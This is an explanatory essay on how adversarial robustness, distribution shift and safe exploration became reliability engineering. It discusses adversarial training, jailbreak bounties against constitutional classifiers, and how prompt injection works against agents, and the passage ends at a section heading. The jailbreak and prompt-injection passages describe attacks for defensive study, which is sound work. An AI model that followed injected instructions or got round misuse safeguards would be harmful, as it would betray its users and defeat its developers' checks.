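# How robustness, distribution shift and safe exploration became reliability engineering, and what that shows about AI safety research

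## The 2016 problem list and what reliability engineering means

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It covers both everyday errors in products and the possibility that people lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. Reliability engineering is the older, more settled discipline of making a system perform its function under stated conditions. Its practitioners measure failures, limit the damage each one can do, and assign someone to fix the cause.

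Since 2016, three problems from AI safety research have become, in part, reliability engineering. Adversarial robustness is correct behaviour on inputs chosen to cause an error. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Safe exploration is learning by trying actions while avoiding any that cause unacceptable or irreversible harm.

All three concern machine learning, in which a program gets its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model scores well on an objective function, a formula for how good its outputs are. For a speech recogniser, the objective might be the share of words it gets right. Deployment is when people use the model on inputs that were not in the training data. In reinforcement learning, the data come from the program's own actions.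 The program, called an agent, tries something, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring.

### From superintelligence to accidents

In 2016 the best-known argument for worrying about AI was that a superintelligence, a machine much cleverer than any human, might pursue a badly chosen goal and nobody could stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set the argument out at length two years earlier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from poor design of real systems. The six researchers, who worked at Google Brain (then Google's deep-learning group), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought people could discuss accidents without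 the extreme scenarios, which in their opinion could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They did not dismiss the long-term worry, and they expected the same technical problems to matter more as AI took on more important work. They proposed to study those problems on systems that already existed.

Amodei told the story more personally in Conn's *Transcript* (2016), a podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. At Baidu and Google he had worked on speech recognisers that did very well on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers but terribly on accents or background noise. Then Google's photo software labelled people of colour as gorillas. He had read Bostrom and found the work thought-provoking, but he wanted problems he could test by guessing at a failure, running the system, seeing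 which part of the guess was right, and trying again. He called his difference with the long-term thinkers "tactical".

Amodei and Olah later helped to found the AI company Anthropic, and in a filmed conversation among its co-founders, one of them called the paper "almost a kind of political project". The aim was to collect problems that people already agreed were reasonable, many of them from existing literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. He had talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publication. He added that the list of problems had not held up that well, but that the paper had mattered as an exercise in building consensus.

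The 2016 list persuaded the people it needed to persuade. Amodei recalled that Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and vocal sceptic of long-term AI risk, told a reporter that these were the right people asking the right questions. But a list that has to win over working engineers will tend to contain problems they recognise, which matters for any later claim about how much the list changed.

The two announcements of the paper already differ a little on this point. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote on Google's research blog that the problems were "minor issues today" and would become important for future systems. OpenAI, in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), conceded that many were not new and hoped that collaboration on safety would help everyone build better machine-learning systems.

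### The cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their list of five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot should avoid negative side effects, such as knocking over a vase to finish faster, and reward hacking, such as covering up a mess instead of cleaning it. Scalable oversight means getting it to behave well even though nobody can check every decision. The other two problems were safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift.

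"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its five problems by where the design goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer has written down the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is hard because the right objective takes too many resources to evaluate often. With safe exploration and distribution shift, the objective may be correct, but the system does harm because it has not learned enough yet or because what it learned does not fit its current environment.

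On safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues asked how to make sure that exploratory actions do not have bad or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. A cleaning robot has to experiment to find a better way to mop, but one possible experiment is putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods pick some actions at random or treat every untried action as promising, so nothing in them steers the robot away from the outlet. In a video game, a bad action loses a few points, but a robot helicopter that crashes may never fly or learn again. Designers can write a rule that makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

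To illustrate distribution shift, suppose the robot learned to clean on factory floors, where harsh chemicals work well, and its owner moves it to an office. It may ruin the carpet with those chemicals. If it meets a pet, which it never saw in a factory, it may wash it with soap. In the paper's notation, training draws on a distribution *p*₀ and deployment on a possibly different one, *p*\*. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model to perform well often on *p*\*, and to have some internal sign when it performs badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a human. They emphasised the internal sign. The speech systems some of them had trained often gave wrong transcriptions with high confidence, and a safety check that relies on a learned model, such as one that judges whether a route is clear, can also fail without warning. Recognising that an input is unlike the training data is now called out-of-distribution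 (OOD) detection. Amodei thought the photo software should have been able to do this.

### How adversarial examples became safety work

Amodei and colleagues did not include adversarial robustness among their five problems. They treated security as a different class of problem from accidents. They supported work on security in their introduction and listed it with privacy and fairness in a closing survey of related topics, where they described it as the question of what a malicious adversary can do to a machine-learning system.

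Eight months later, in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and four co-authors called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety". These are inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model err. In their main illustration, the attacker adds a small, calculated disturbance to a picture of a panda, and the model labels it a gibbon with high confidence. Adversarial images can still work after being printed. In one case, a classifier labeled a smartphone photograph of a printed adversarial image of a washer as a safe.

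They argued that work on adversarial examples was safety research because it could help with what they considered the field's hardest question, how to get agents much more intelligent than humans to behave as their designers intended. Adversarial examples show that even simple, present-day algorithms behave in unintended ways, so by studying them researchers could start making some progress on that question immediately. This argument depends mostly on an analogy between the simple case and the hard one. An image classifier and a very capable agent may depart from their designers' intentions for different reasons and need different fixes.

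Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave the classification a more exact basis in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They built a benchmark at DeepMind of grid worlds, at most ten cells by ten, each of which isolates one safety problem. Every world has a reward function *R*, which the agent receives, and a performance function *R*\*, which measures what the designers want and which the agent never observes. Leike and colleagues called a case where *R* and *R*\* differ a specification problem, since the agent is pursuing the wrong objective. If the two are identical, they called it a robustness problem, in which the objective is right but something about the circumstances makes it hard to achieve.

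Leike and colleagues put distribution shift, safe exploration, robustness to adversaries and self-modification in the robustness group. In the distribution-shift world, an agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. In the safe-exploration world, a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island without touching the water, even while it is learning. The adversarial world has two boxes, one with a reward inside. A "foe" predicts the agent's next choice from its earlier ones and puts the reward in the other box, so the agent does best by choosing unpredictably. The team tested two reinforcement-learning algorithms of the time, and both struggled to reach the best achievable score on the robustness problems.

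The two-box task is quite different from an image of a panda altered to fool a classifier, but Leike and colleagues cited adversarial examples as related work, and in both cases an opponent chooses the conditions. Later work kept the grouping. Dan Hendrycks, with Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt (2021), put robustness first among four problems in a new roadmap for the field. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written the 2016 list. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, included adversarial examples in a series of briefs on key concepts in AI safety.

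Not everyone classes adversarial examples as a safety problem. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves "safety" for unintentional failures and "security" for deliberate attacks, which would make adversarial examples a security problem. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) defines security as protecting a system from its environment and safety as protecting the environment from the system. Goodfellow and his co-authors worried about an attack in which someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as another sign. By Khlaaf's definitions, the stickers are a security matter and the collision that follows is a safety matter, so adversarial robustness belongs to both.

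### Reliable and unsafe, safe and unreliable

Engineers use "reliable" more narrowly than most people do. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, so reliability can only be judged against a specification. For AI, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that calling a system reliable requires a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs and tools for which the claim holds), and evidence from testing and from use. They consider an average benchmark score insufficient because it measures capability, not how the system will behave over repeated use. If a developer changes the model, the documents it searches or the tools it calls, the old evidence no longer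 covers the affected parts, and someone has to test them again.

Safety, by contrast, is about the harm a system causes, whether or not it meets its specification. In Khlaaf's example of an automated car, a system requirement is that the car get into the right lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if that would force other road users to brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit. A car could meet the system requirement on every trip and still run people off the road.

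The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how a reliable system can be unsafe. When the spacecraft's landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals. Following the specification, engineers had written the onboard software to treat such signals as touchdown, so it shut down the engines and the craft crashed. According to Dulac and colleagues, the legs and the software both performed correctly, but the designers had missed an interaction between them.

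In the opposite case, an operator ignores the prescribed procedure because following it in those circumstances would cause an accident. The operator is unreliable by the standard of the procedure, but the deviation keeps the plant safe. The accident at Three Mile Island, by contrast, happened while operators were following their training. Safety and reliability can also compete for the same resources. A navy could cut accidents on its aircraft carriers by landing planes only in perfect weather with its most experienced pilots, but this would be poor training for combat.

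Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply the distinction to machine learning. They treat robustness to disturbed inputs as a property of a component, necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. One of their examples is a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients, using the cost of care as a proxy for how ill a patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

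Pan and colleagues try to close the gap by widening the definition of failure to include unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. They also count abstaining for lack of support as a success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise makes safety, meaning how severe the consequences of failures are, one of four dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability. A wider definition helps with any harm that somebody has thought to write down, but it would not have saved the lander, whose designers did not know what they had left out. Khlaaf is sceptical for the related reason that some techniques AI developers borrow from hardware reliability assume that parts fail at random, whereas software fails because of its design.

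These definitions also explain why some of the 2016 problems suit reliability engineering better than others. Research on distribution shift, safe exploration and adversarial robustness takes the objective as given and studies whether the system still meets it on unfamiliar inputs, during learning or under attack. Avoiding side effects fits less well, because a robot that breaks a vase can still meet a specification that doesn't mention vases.

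### Three tests of absorption

In Conn's interview, Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, repeated the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down; they just call it building bridges. A safety problem is absorbed when it similarly passes from safety research into ordinary work. One can look for this absorption in three places.

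One test is whether people without a safety motive work on the problem. Amodei said in the same interview that he was content for much of the field to think "I just want to make a better speech system". Distribution shift in speech passes this test if a researcher with that attitude works on accents and noisy recordings. Motives are hard to observe from outside, so they have to be inferred from job descriptions and the stated purpose of the work.

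Another is demand from customers, operators or regulators, who ask for the property in a contract, a purchasing checklist or a statute. Kroll and colleagues warn about symbolic compliance, in which an organisation follows risk management procedures without reducing any risk. A requirement is therefore better evidence when somebody tests whether the system meets it.

The last is that engineers treat a failure as a defect, with an owner and a budget. In 2016 this was unsettled. Baum wondered whether the law should hold the company or its programmers liable for an error like the one in Google's photo software, given that neither had wanted it. Reliability engineers handle such cases with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, in which they report each failure, find its cause and fix it. Pan and colleagues extend this system to AI and count retraining a model or tightening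 its permissions as a repair.

A problem can pass one of these tests and fail another, and the everyday part of a problem can pass all three while the part that worried safety researchers does not. A problem can also become part of reliability engineering without being solved. Brake failure in cars, for example, would easily pass all three tests, but it still happens.

People commonly interpret what happened to the three problems after 2016 in two ways. Some conclude that safety and capability are inseparable, because a system that fails less often is also more useful. Others conclude that safety researchers chose problems the market would have solved without them.

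## Adversarial robustness, from image classifiers to product safeguards

Researchers gave adversarial robustness a precise mathematical definition in 2017, but for several years hardly any companies asked for robust models. Demand came later, with chatbots, and was for protection against a different kind of attack.

### The worst case within a budget

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns a label. Ordinary training looks for a model that makes few mistakes on average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted a model that still does well after an attacker has altered every picture in the most harmful way the rules allow. Their formula for this goal is:

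min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ], with (*x*, *y*) from *D*

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, *D* is the distribution of such pairs, and E is the average over *D*. The parameters *θ* are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The loss *L* measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. The attacker's change is *δ*, which slightly raises or lowers each pixel's value, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may choose from, also called the perturbation budget. In the most common version, no pixel may change by more than a small amount *ε*, so a person would still see the same picture.

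Inside the brackets, the attacker picks the *δ* that makes the loss as large as possible. The trainer picks the *θ* that keeps this worst-case loss small. If the trainer can get it close to zero, no change in *S* will fool the model, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside *S*. Mądry and colleagues preferred this approach to defending against one known attack at a time.

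Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a simple model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, so all 10,000 changes increase the output. If the weights have an average size of 0.5, the output rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 50. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and typically move the output by about 0.5.

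Over short distances, a neural network often behaves almost as if it were linear. The attacker can therefore calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each pixel, and use its signs in place of the signs of the weights. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by *ε* in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues trained their networks by playing both sides of the game. One of their tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker's budget was 8. The training went as follows:

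1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient and move every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel ends up more than 8 away from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
3. Repeat the previous step until the attack has taken seven steps.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the correct labels.
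5. Take the next batch and attack the updated model afresh.

The repeated steps matter. When the one-step attack was allowed to make large changes to each picture, networks trained against it learned to cope with that attack but had no resistance to the longer one. Small networks learned only to put every picture in the same class, while larger ones did better, an early hint that robustness might rise with capability.

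On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network got 95.2% of unaltered pictures right after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, which means it made more than two and a half times as many mistakes. Under the hardest attack in the study, the adversarially trained network got 45.8% right, which Mądry and colleagues called significant but "still far from satisfactory". On handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network kept at least 89% accuracy under every attack they tried.

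Adversarial training also takes more computation. An ordinary training step calculates gradients once, and seven attack steps add seven more calculations, so training takes roughly eight times as long. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) warns that this overhead can be prohibitive for large models, which gain the most from adversarial training. A company that used adversarial training for an image recognition product in 2018 would have paid several times more to train it, and the product would have made more mistakes for ordinary customers.

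### Defences that failed better tests

Nobody can efficiently calculate the exact worst case for a large network, so researchers run an attack and report how often the model is still right. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look strong. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted 18 published defences that were less robust than their inventors had reported. Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye had shown this in three papers by attacking the defences more carefully.

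Gilmer and colleagues also described a warning sign they called hardness inversion. Some papers reported that their model resisted an attacker who knew everything about it better than one who knew very little. The better-informed attacker should do at least as well, since it can ignore the extra information and copy the other one, so this result usually means that the supposedly stronger attack got stuck. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), the version of adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues survived strong attacks in 2018 that defeated many other leading defences.

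The field responded with a common test. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that evaluates every model with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and its maintainers also invite outsiders to try attacks tailored to a particular defence. On RobustBench, a CIFAR-10 model from 2019 scores 59.5% with the same budget of 8. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2021 model at 66.1% in a snapshot from March 2026, and CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a 2023 model at 71.1%. The record is higher still, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network first.

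Progress has therefore been real but slow. A model that scores 71% still gets nearly three in ten small photographs wrong when an attacker can make barely visible changes, on a task with only ten possible answers. The loss of ordinary accuracy has shrunk more than robustness has improved. One 2023 model in the *Auto-ART* snapshot gets 93.7% of unaltered pictures right, close to what Mądry and colleagues got without any defence, but only 63.9% under attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still calls some loss of ordinary accuracy a common trade-off. Interest in this contest may also have faded, since the newest of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from RobustBench date from 2024.

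### An attack without attackers

By 2018 well over fifty papers had studied defences under much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly. That year Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether anyone attacking a real system would face those limits. One of the group, Ian Goodfellow, had helped write OpenAI's post a year earlier calling adversarial examples a concrete problem in AI safety. They looked for a product or service that somebody would want to attack and could attack only with changes nobody would notice, but didn't find a compelling example.

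The OpenAI post had warned that stickers could make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also blows stop signs down, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The researchers saw no obvious reason to want a classifier that resists imperceptible changes but reads ordinary signs less accurately.

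Real attackers face different limits. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can alter the video visibly, because viewers who pay nothing will put up with it. A spammer writes the message from scratch and only needs it to deliver the advertisement. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything. These contests are also repeated, so the defender can learn from the last attack. Many of these contests were old by 2018, and spam filtering was already a valuable business.

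Gilmer and colleagues objected to the choice of *S*, but accepted that there might be good reasons unrelated to security to study small perturbations. Later events have mostly supported them on security. People who attack chatbots write whatever they like rather than making imperceptible changes to a random sentence.

### What companies did in 2020

Companies were not very interested in adversarial examples either. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems from attack. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking, healthcare, government and cybersecurity. At each organisation, the team spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same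 person.

All 28 organisations said the security of AI systems mattered to their business. But of the 25 that gave a usable answer, only 3 said they secured their machine-learning systems, and 22 said they did not have the right tools. Five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was more worried about targeted phishing and malware.

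The team also asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, and six chose theft of the model. Two chose adversarial examples, and nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, perhaps because none of the organisations made things like cars or drones. The sample left out startups and leaned towards organisations with a professional interest in security, so the average company was probably even less prepared.

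Part of the trouble was that users of machine learning relied on their suppliers to secure it. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning toolkits were already secure against manipulation because large companies had published them. Organisations that rented machine learning as a cloud service expected the provider to make it robust. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites another set of interviews, with 72 participants, which found that practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy threats because they put functionality first.

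Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted to solve this with a procedure software companies already used. In 2001 a worm called Code Red exploited a single faulty line in Microsoft's web server. The following January Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months while security experts and developers fixed known bugs together. The Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for catching security flaws before release, grew out of that work. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 2020 some 122 organisations had adopted the practices in some form. The team found that machine learning lacked most of the equivalent parts, including a shared catalogue of attacks, severity scores, plans for responding to incidents and regular attack testing by an independent team. Facebook had just become the first company to set up such a team for AI.

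### Chatbots and agents create demand

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which a developer trains on huge amounts of text so that it can respond to prompts, the text that users type. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to provide help its developer wants it to withhold. Fooling an image classifier took expertise and usually produced only a wrong label. But anyone can try to jailbreak a chatbot, and if it works, they get something they wanted from a product with the company's name on it.

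The companies worry most that a model could help people without scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in an area and in effect remove the model's safeguards. They argued that one dangerous answer is of limited use to a novice, who would need detailed help with many steps and couldn't tell whether the help was correct.

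Agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to read email, browse the web or buy things, brought a different problem called prompt injection. An agent's instructions and the material it works on both arrive as text, so if someone has planted an instruction in a web page or an email, the agent may follow it as though it came from the user. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, prompt injection harms the user. A customer who asks for a summary of the day's email and finds that the agent has sent private files to a stranger will consider the product broken, which it is by Pan and colleagues' wider definition of failure.

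Developers combine several defences. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. They add classifiers, usually smaller models, that check the main model's inputs and outputs and stop exchanges that look dangerous. They limit an agent's access to tools, for instance by requiring the user's approval before any payment, so that an injected instruction does less damage if it gets through. They also pay outsiders to attack the system and report what they find, which is called red teaming or, when each discovery earns a reward, a bug bounty. Sharma and colleagues borrow an image from accident research and compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice often covers.

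Mądry and colleagues used the min-max formula to try to make the classifier itself correct on every permitted input. A company that screens prompts, restricts tools and pays testers is doing something much closer to reliability engineering. It assumes that the model will sometimes fail, and tries to make those failures rare and limit the harm they cause.

### What classifiers stop and what they cost

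Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they call a constitution. For example, explaining school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model then wrote many training examples of both kinds. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the list and retrain the classifiers. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway through.

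To test a prototype, the team invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got all ten answers at even half the level of detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed at first to show a successful jailbreak, but the classifiers had flagged the content, and it got through because engineers had made a mistake in connecting them to the model. Ordinary software errors can also defeat a safeguard, and this one was found only because people were attacking the whole system.

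The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version and tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts not seen in training. With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% when it relied only on the model's own training. The second version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These figures are much better than any from adversarial training, but the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, not the second version.

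A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, tried to improve both sides of the trade-off. The team found new weaknesses in the existing classifiers and then built three replacements. The one that uses the least compute starts with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal signals that the guarded model already produces as it writes. If the probe flags an exchange, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier examines it as well. The team counted an attack as serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

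| System | Compute, relative to the earlier system | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate checks on prompt and answer | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
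| Probe, then a larger classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and easy to measure. The 3.5% is a share of the compute the earlier classifiers used, so it is an even smaller share of the compute used to run the guarded model. The refusal rate comes from December 2025, when the team ran the final system silently on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it would have refused about one query in 2,000. Some of those queries presumably deserved refusal, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower.

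Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported, a nearly eightfold improvement. The improvement is much smaller against the Cunningham team's own version of the earlier system, which refused only 0.073% of queries. Two of the alternatives refused fewer queries than the final system. An average over all traffic is also a poor measure of how often the filter affects the people most likely to run into it. When the team tested the probe by itself, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

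The evidence that the new system protects better is weaker than the evidence that it needs less computation. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four serious attacks. The testers found one, in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. If the new system were no safer than the old one, they would still have found one or none about one time in nine. They found no universal jailbreak against the final system. Bounty participants found none that drew fully detailed answers from the two-classifier version, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools, so how safe a system looks depends partly on who tests it.

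An attacker who gets past the filter may get worse answers from the model. Two of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues studied lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. The team didn't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that lowers accuracy less.

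OpenAI described a similar system in its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. A system card is a document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier decides whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject such as biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines the conversation.

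Anthropic's figures all concern weapons, so they don't measure protection against prompt injection. An instruction to forward someone's email contains nothing that a weapons classifier would detect.

### Robustness as a condition of release

Cunningham and colleagues called their system "production-grade" in January 2026, but by November Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Dario Amodei, the first author of the 2016 problem list and now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He said the company had also limited internal use of one frontier model while staff continued testing it and strengthened their monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay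 for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage.

News reports sometimes merged the release pause with another decision in the same essay, to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Amodei's reasons for that delay were the security of the company's systems and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Only the release pause is about adversarial robustness. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons.

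The filters didn't necessarily get worse between January and November. A classifier that misses one serious attack in 200,000 attempts may be good enough if the model behind it can give an attacker only modest help. If the next model could give much more dangerous help, the same miss would do more harm, so the developer has to lower the failure rate before release. Engineers set requirements for bridges and aircraft in much the same way, according to what happens if a part fails. Unlike most bridges, though, safeguards face attackers who look for their weakest point, and the requirements can rise every few months as models become more capable.

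Microsoft's two-month halt in 2002 is an obvious precedent, but Microsoft stopped after a worm had spread through its customers' servers. The Anthropic case is unusual in that the company stopped because its classifiers had fallen short of its own standard. Amodei describes the company's measures as voluntary and unilateral.

It is less clear that customers wanted the pause. Amodei believes that "market-like forces" can spread good safety practices, but his main example comes from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in it. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. Investors did not seem to mind the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news.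 But the company had joined the stock market only 11 days before, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and a single jump in a newly listed share is weak evidence that the market rewards robustness. Amodei does not want to leave the matter to the market. According to Ortutay, he also called for rules that would block the deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

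### How far the absorption has gone

Misuse safeguards now pass the test about defects quite clearly. In 2020 most organisations had no tools for dealing with misuse, and many assumed their suppliers were responsible for it. Anthropic now has a safeguards team with responsibility and a budget for failures. It counts serious attacks per thousand attempts, tracks refusals and compute, and delays a launch if the results aren't good enough.

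The evidence on demand for robustness is more mixed. Developers now have strong reasons of their own to want it, since a jailbreak is embarrassing and an injected instruction can harm a paying customer, and legislators have begun to require it. But Anthropic set itself the strictest standard in these sources, the one that stopped its releases.

People who work on safeguards for commercial reasons are also hard to separate from those who do it for safety, because both motives have led to the same engineering. Many bounty hunters presumably want the money, and an engineer who makes a classifier forty times cheaper is doing familiar product work. Yet Sharma and colleagues did their work under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote to manage severe risks from its models.

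Companies have hardly adopted the original image problem. Researchers still compete on it, but Siva Kumar and colleagues found almost no demand for a solution, and Gilmer and colleagues had explained why there might be no demand. Companies did take up the wider idea that somebody will choose inputs to make a model fail, and the habit of testing a defence by attacking it as hard as possible.

They did not get a guarantee. Mądry and colleagues could define one because they had a precise set *S* of permitted changes. Nobody has a useful definition of *S* for a chatbot, whose users may type anything, so a developer can only report how long a particular group tried to break it and what they found. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually find a way round defences that once worked.

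The classifiers also do not repair the weakness that first interested safety researchers in adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues took the success of tiny perturbations as a sign that models do not learn the underlying concepts robustly. A filter around a language model can stop a dangerous answer from reaching the user, but it does not make the model any less likely to write one.

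## Distribution shift, from unfamiliar inputs to production monitoring

A model can also fail without being attacked, because the inputs it receives in use differ from its training data. This eventually happens to almost every deployed model, and companies now have routine procedures for it.

Amodei and colleagues wanted a model trained on *p*₀ to perform well on *p*\* and to detect when it doesn't. They assumed that the developer has plenty of labelled data (examples with the correct answer attached) from training but little or none from deployment. Most of the difficulty comes from the missing labels, because a developer who had them could count the model's mistakes.

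### What can change

Suppose a hospital uses a model to diagnose an infection. The model misdiagnoses 5% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, perhaps because its training data included few older patients. When the developer tested it, 90% of the patients were younger, so the overall error rate was 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. Then the hospital takes over a geriatric clinic, and 60% of the hospital's patients are now older. The error rate nearly triples to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%, although the model is as accurate as before within each age group.

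Statisticians call this covariate shift. If *x* is what the model knows about a patient and *y* is the correct diagnosis, *p*(*x*) has changed but *p*(*y*|*x*) has not, so a 75-year-old with a given set of symptoms is just as likely to have the infection as before.

In label shift, the frequency of outcomes changes, but patients with each outcome look the same as before. During an epidemic, the share of patients with an infection might rise from 2% to 20%. A model that learned to treat the infection as rare will then miss too many cases.

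In concept shift, the relation between *x* and *y* changes. A new strain might cause symptoms that used to mean a cold, so the same symptoms should now get a different diagnosis. More data from before the change wouldn't help, because the old diagnoses are now wrong.

Real shifts often combine these, but the distinction still matters because each method for handling shift assumes that something has stayed the same.

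### Importance weights

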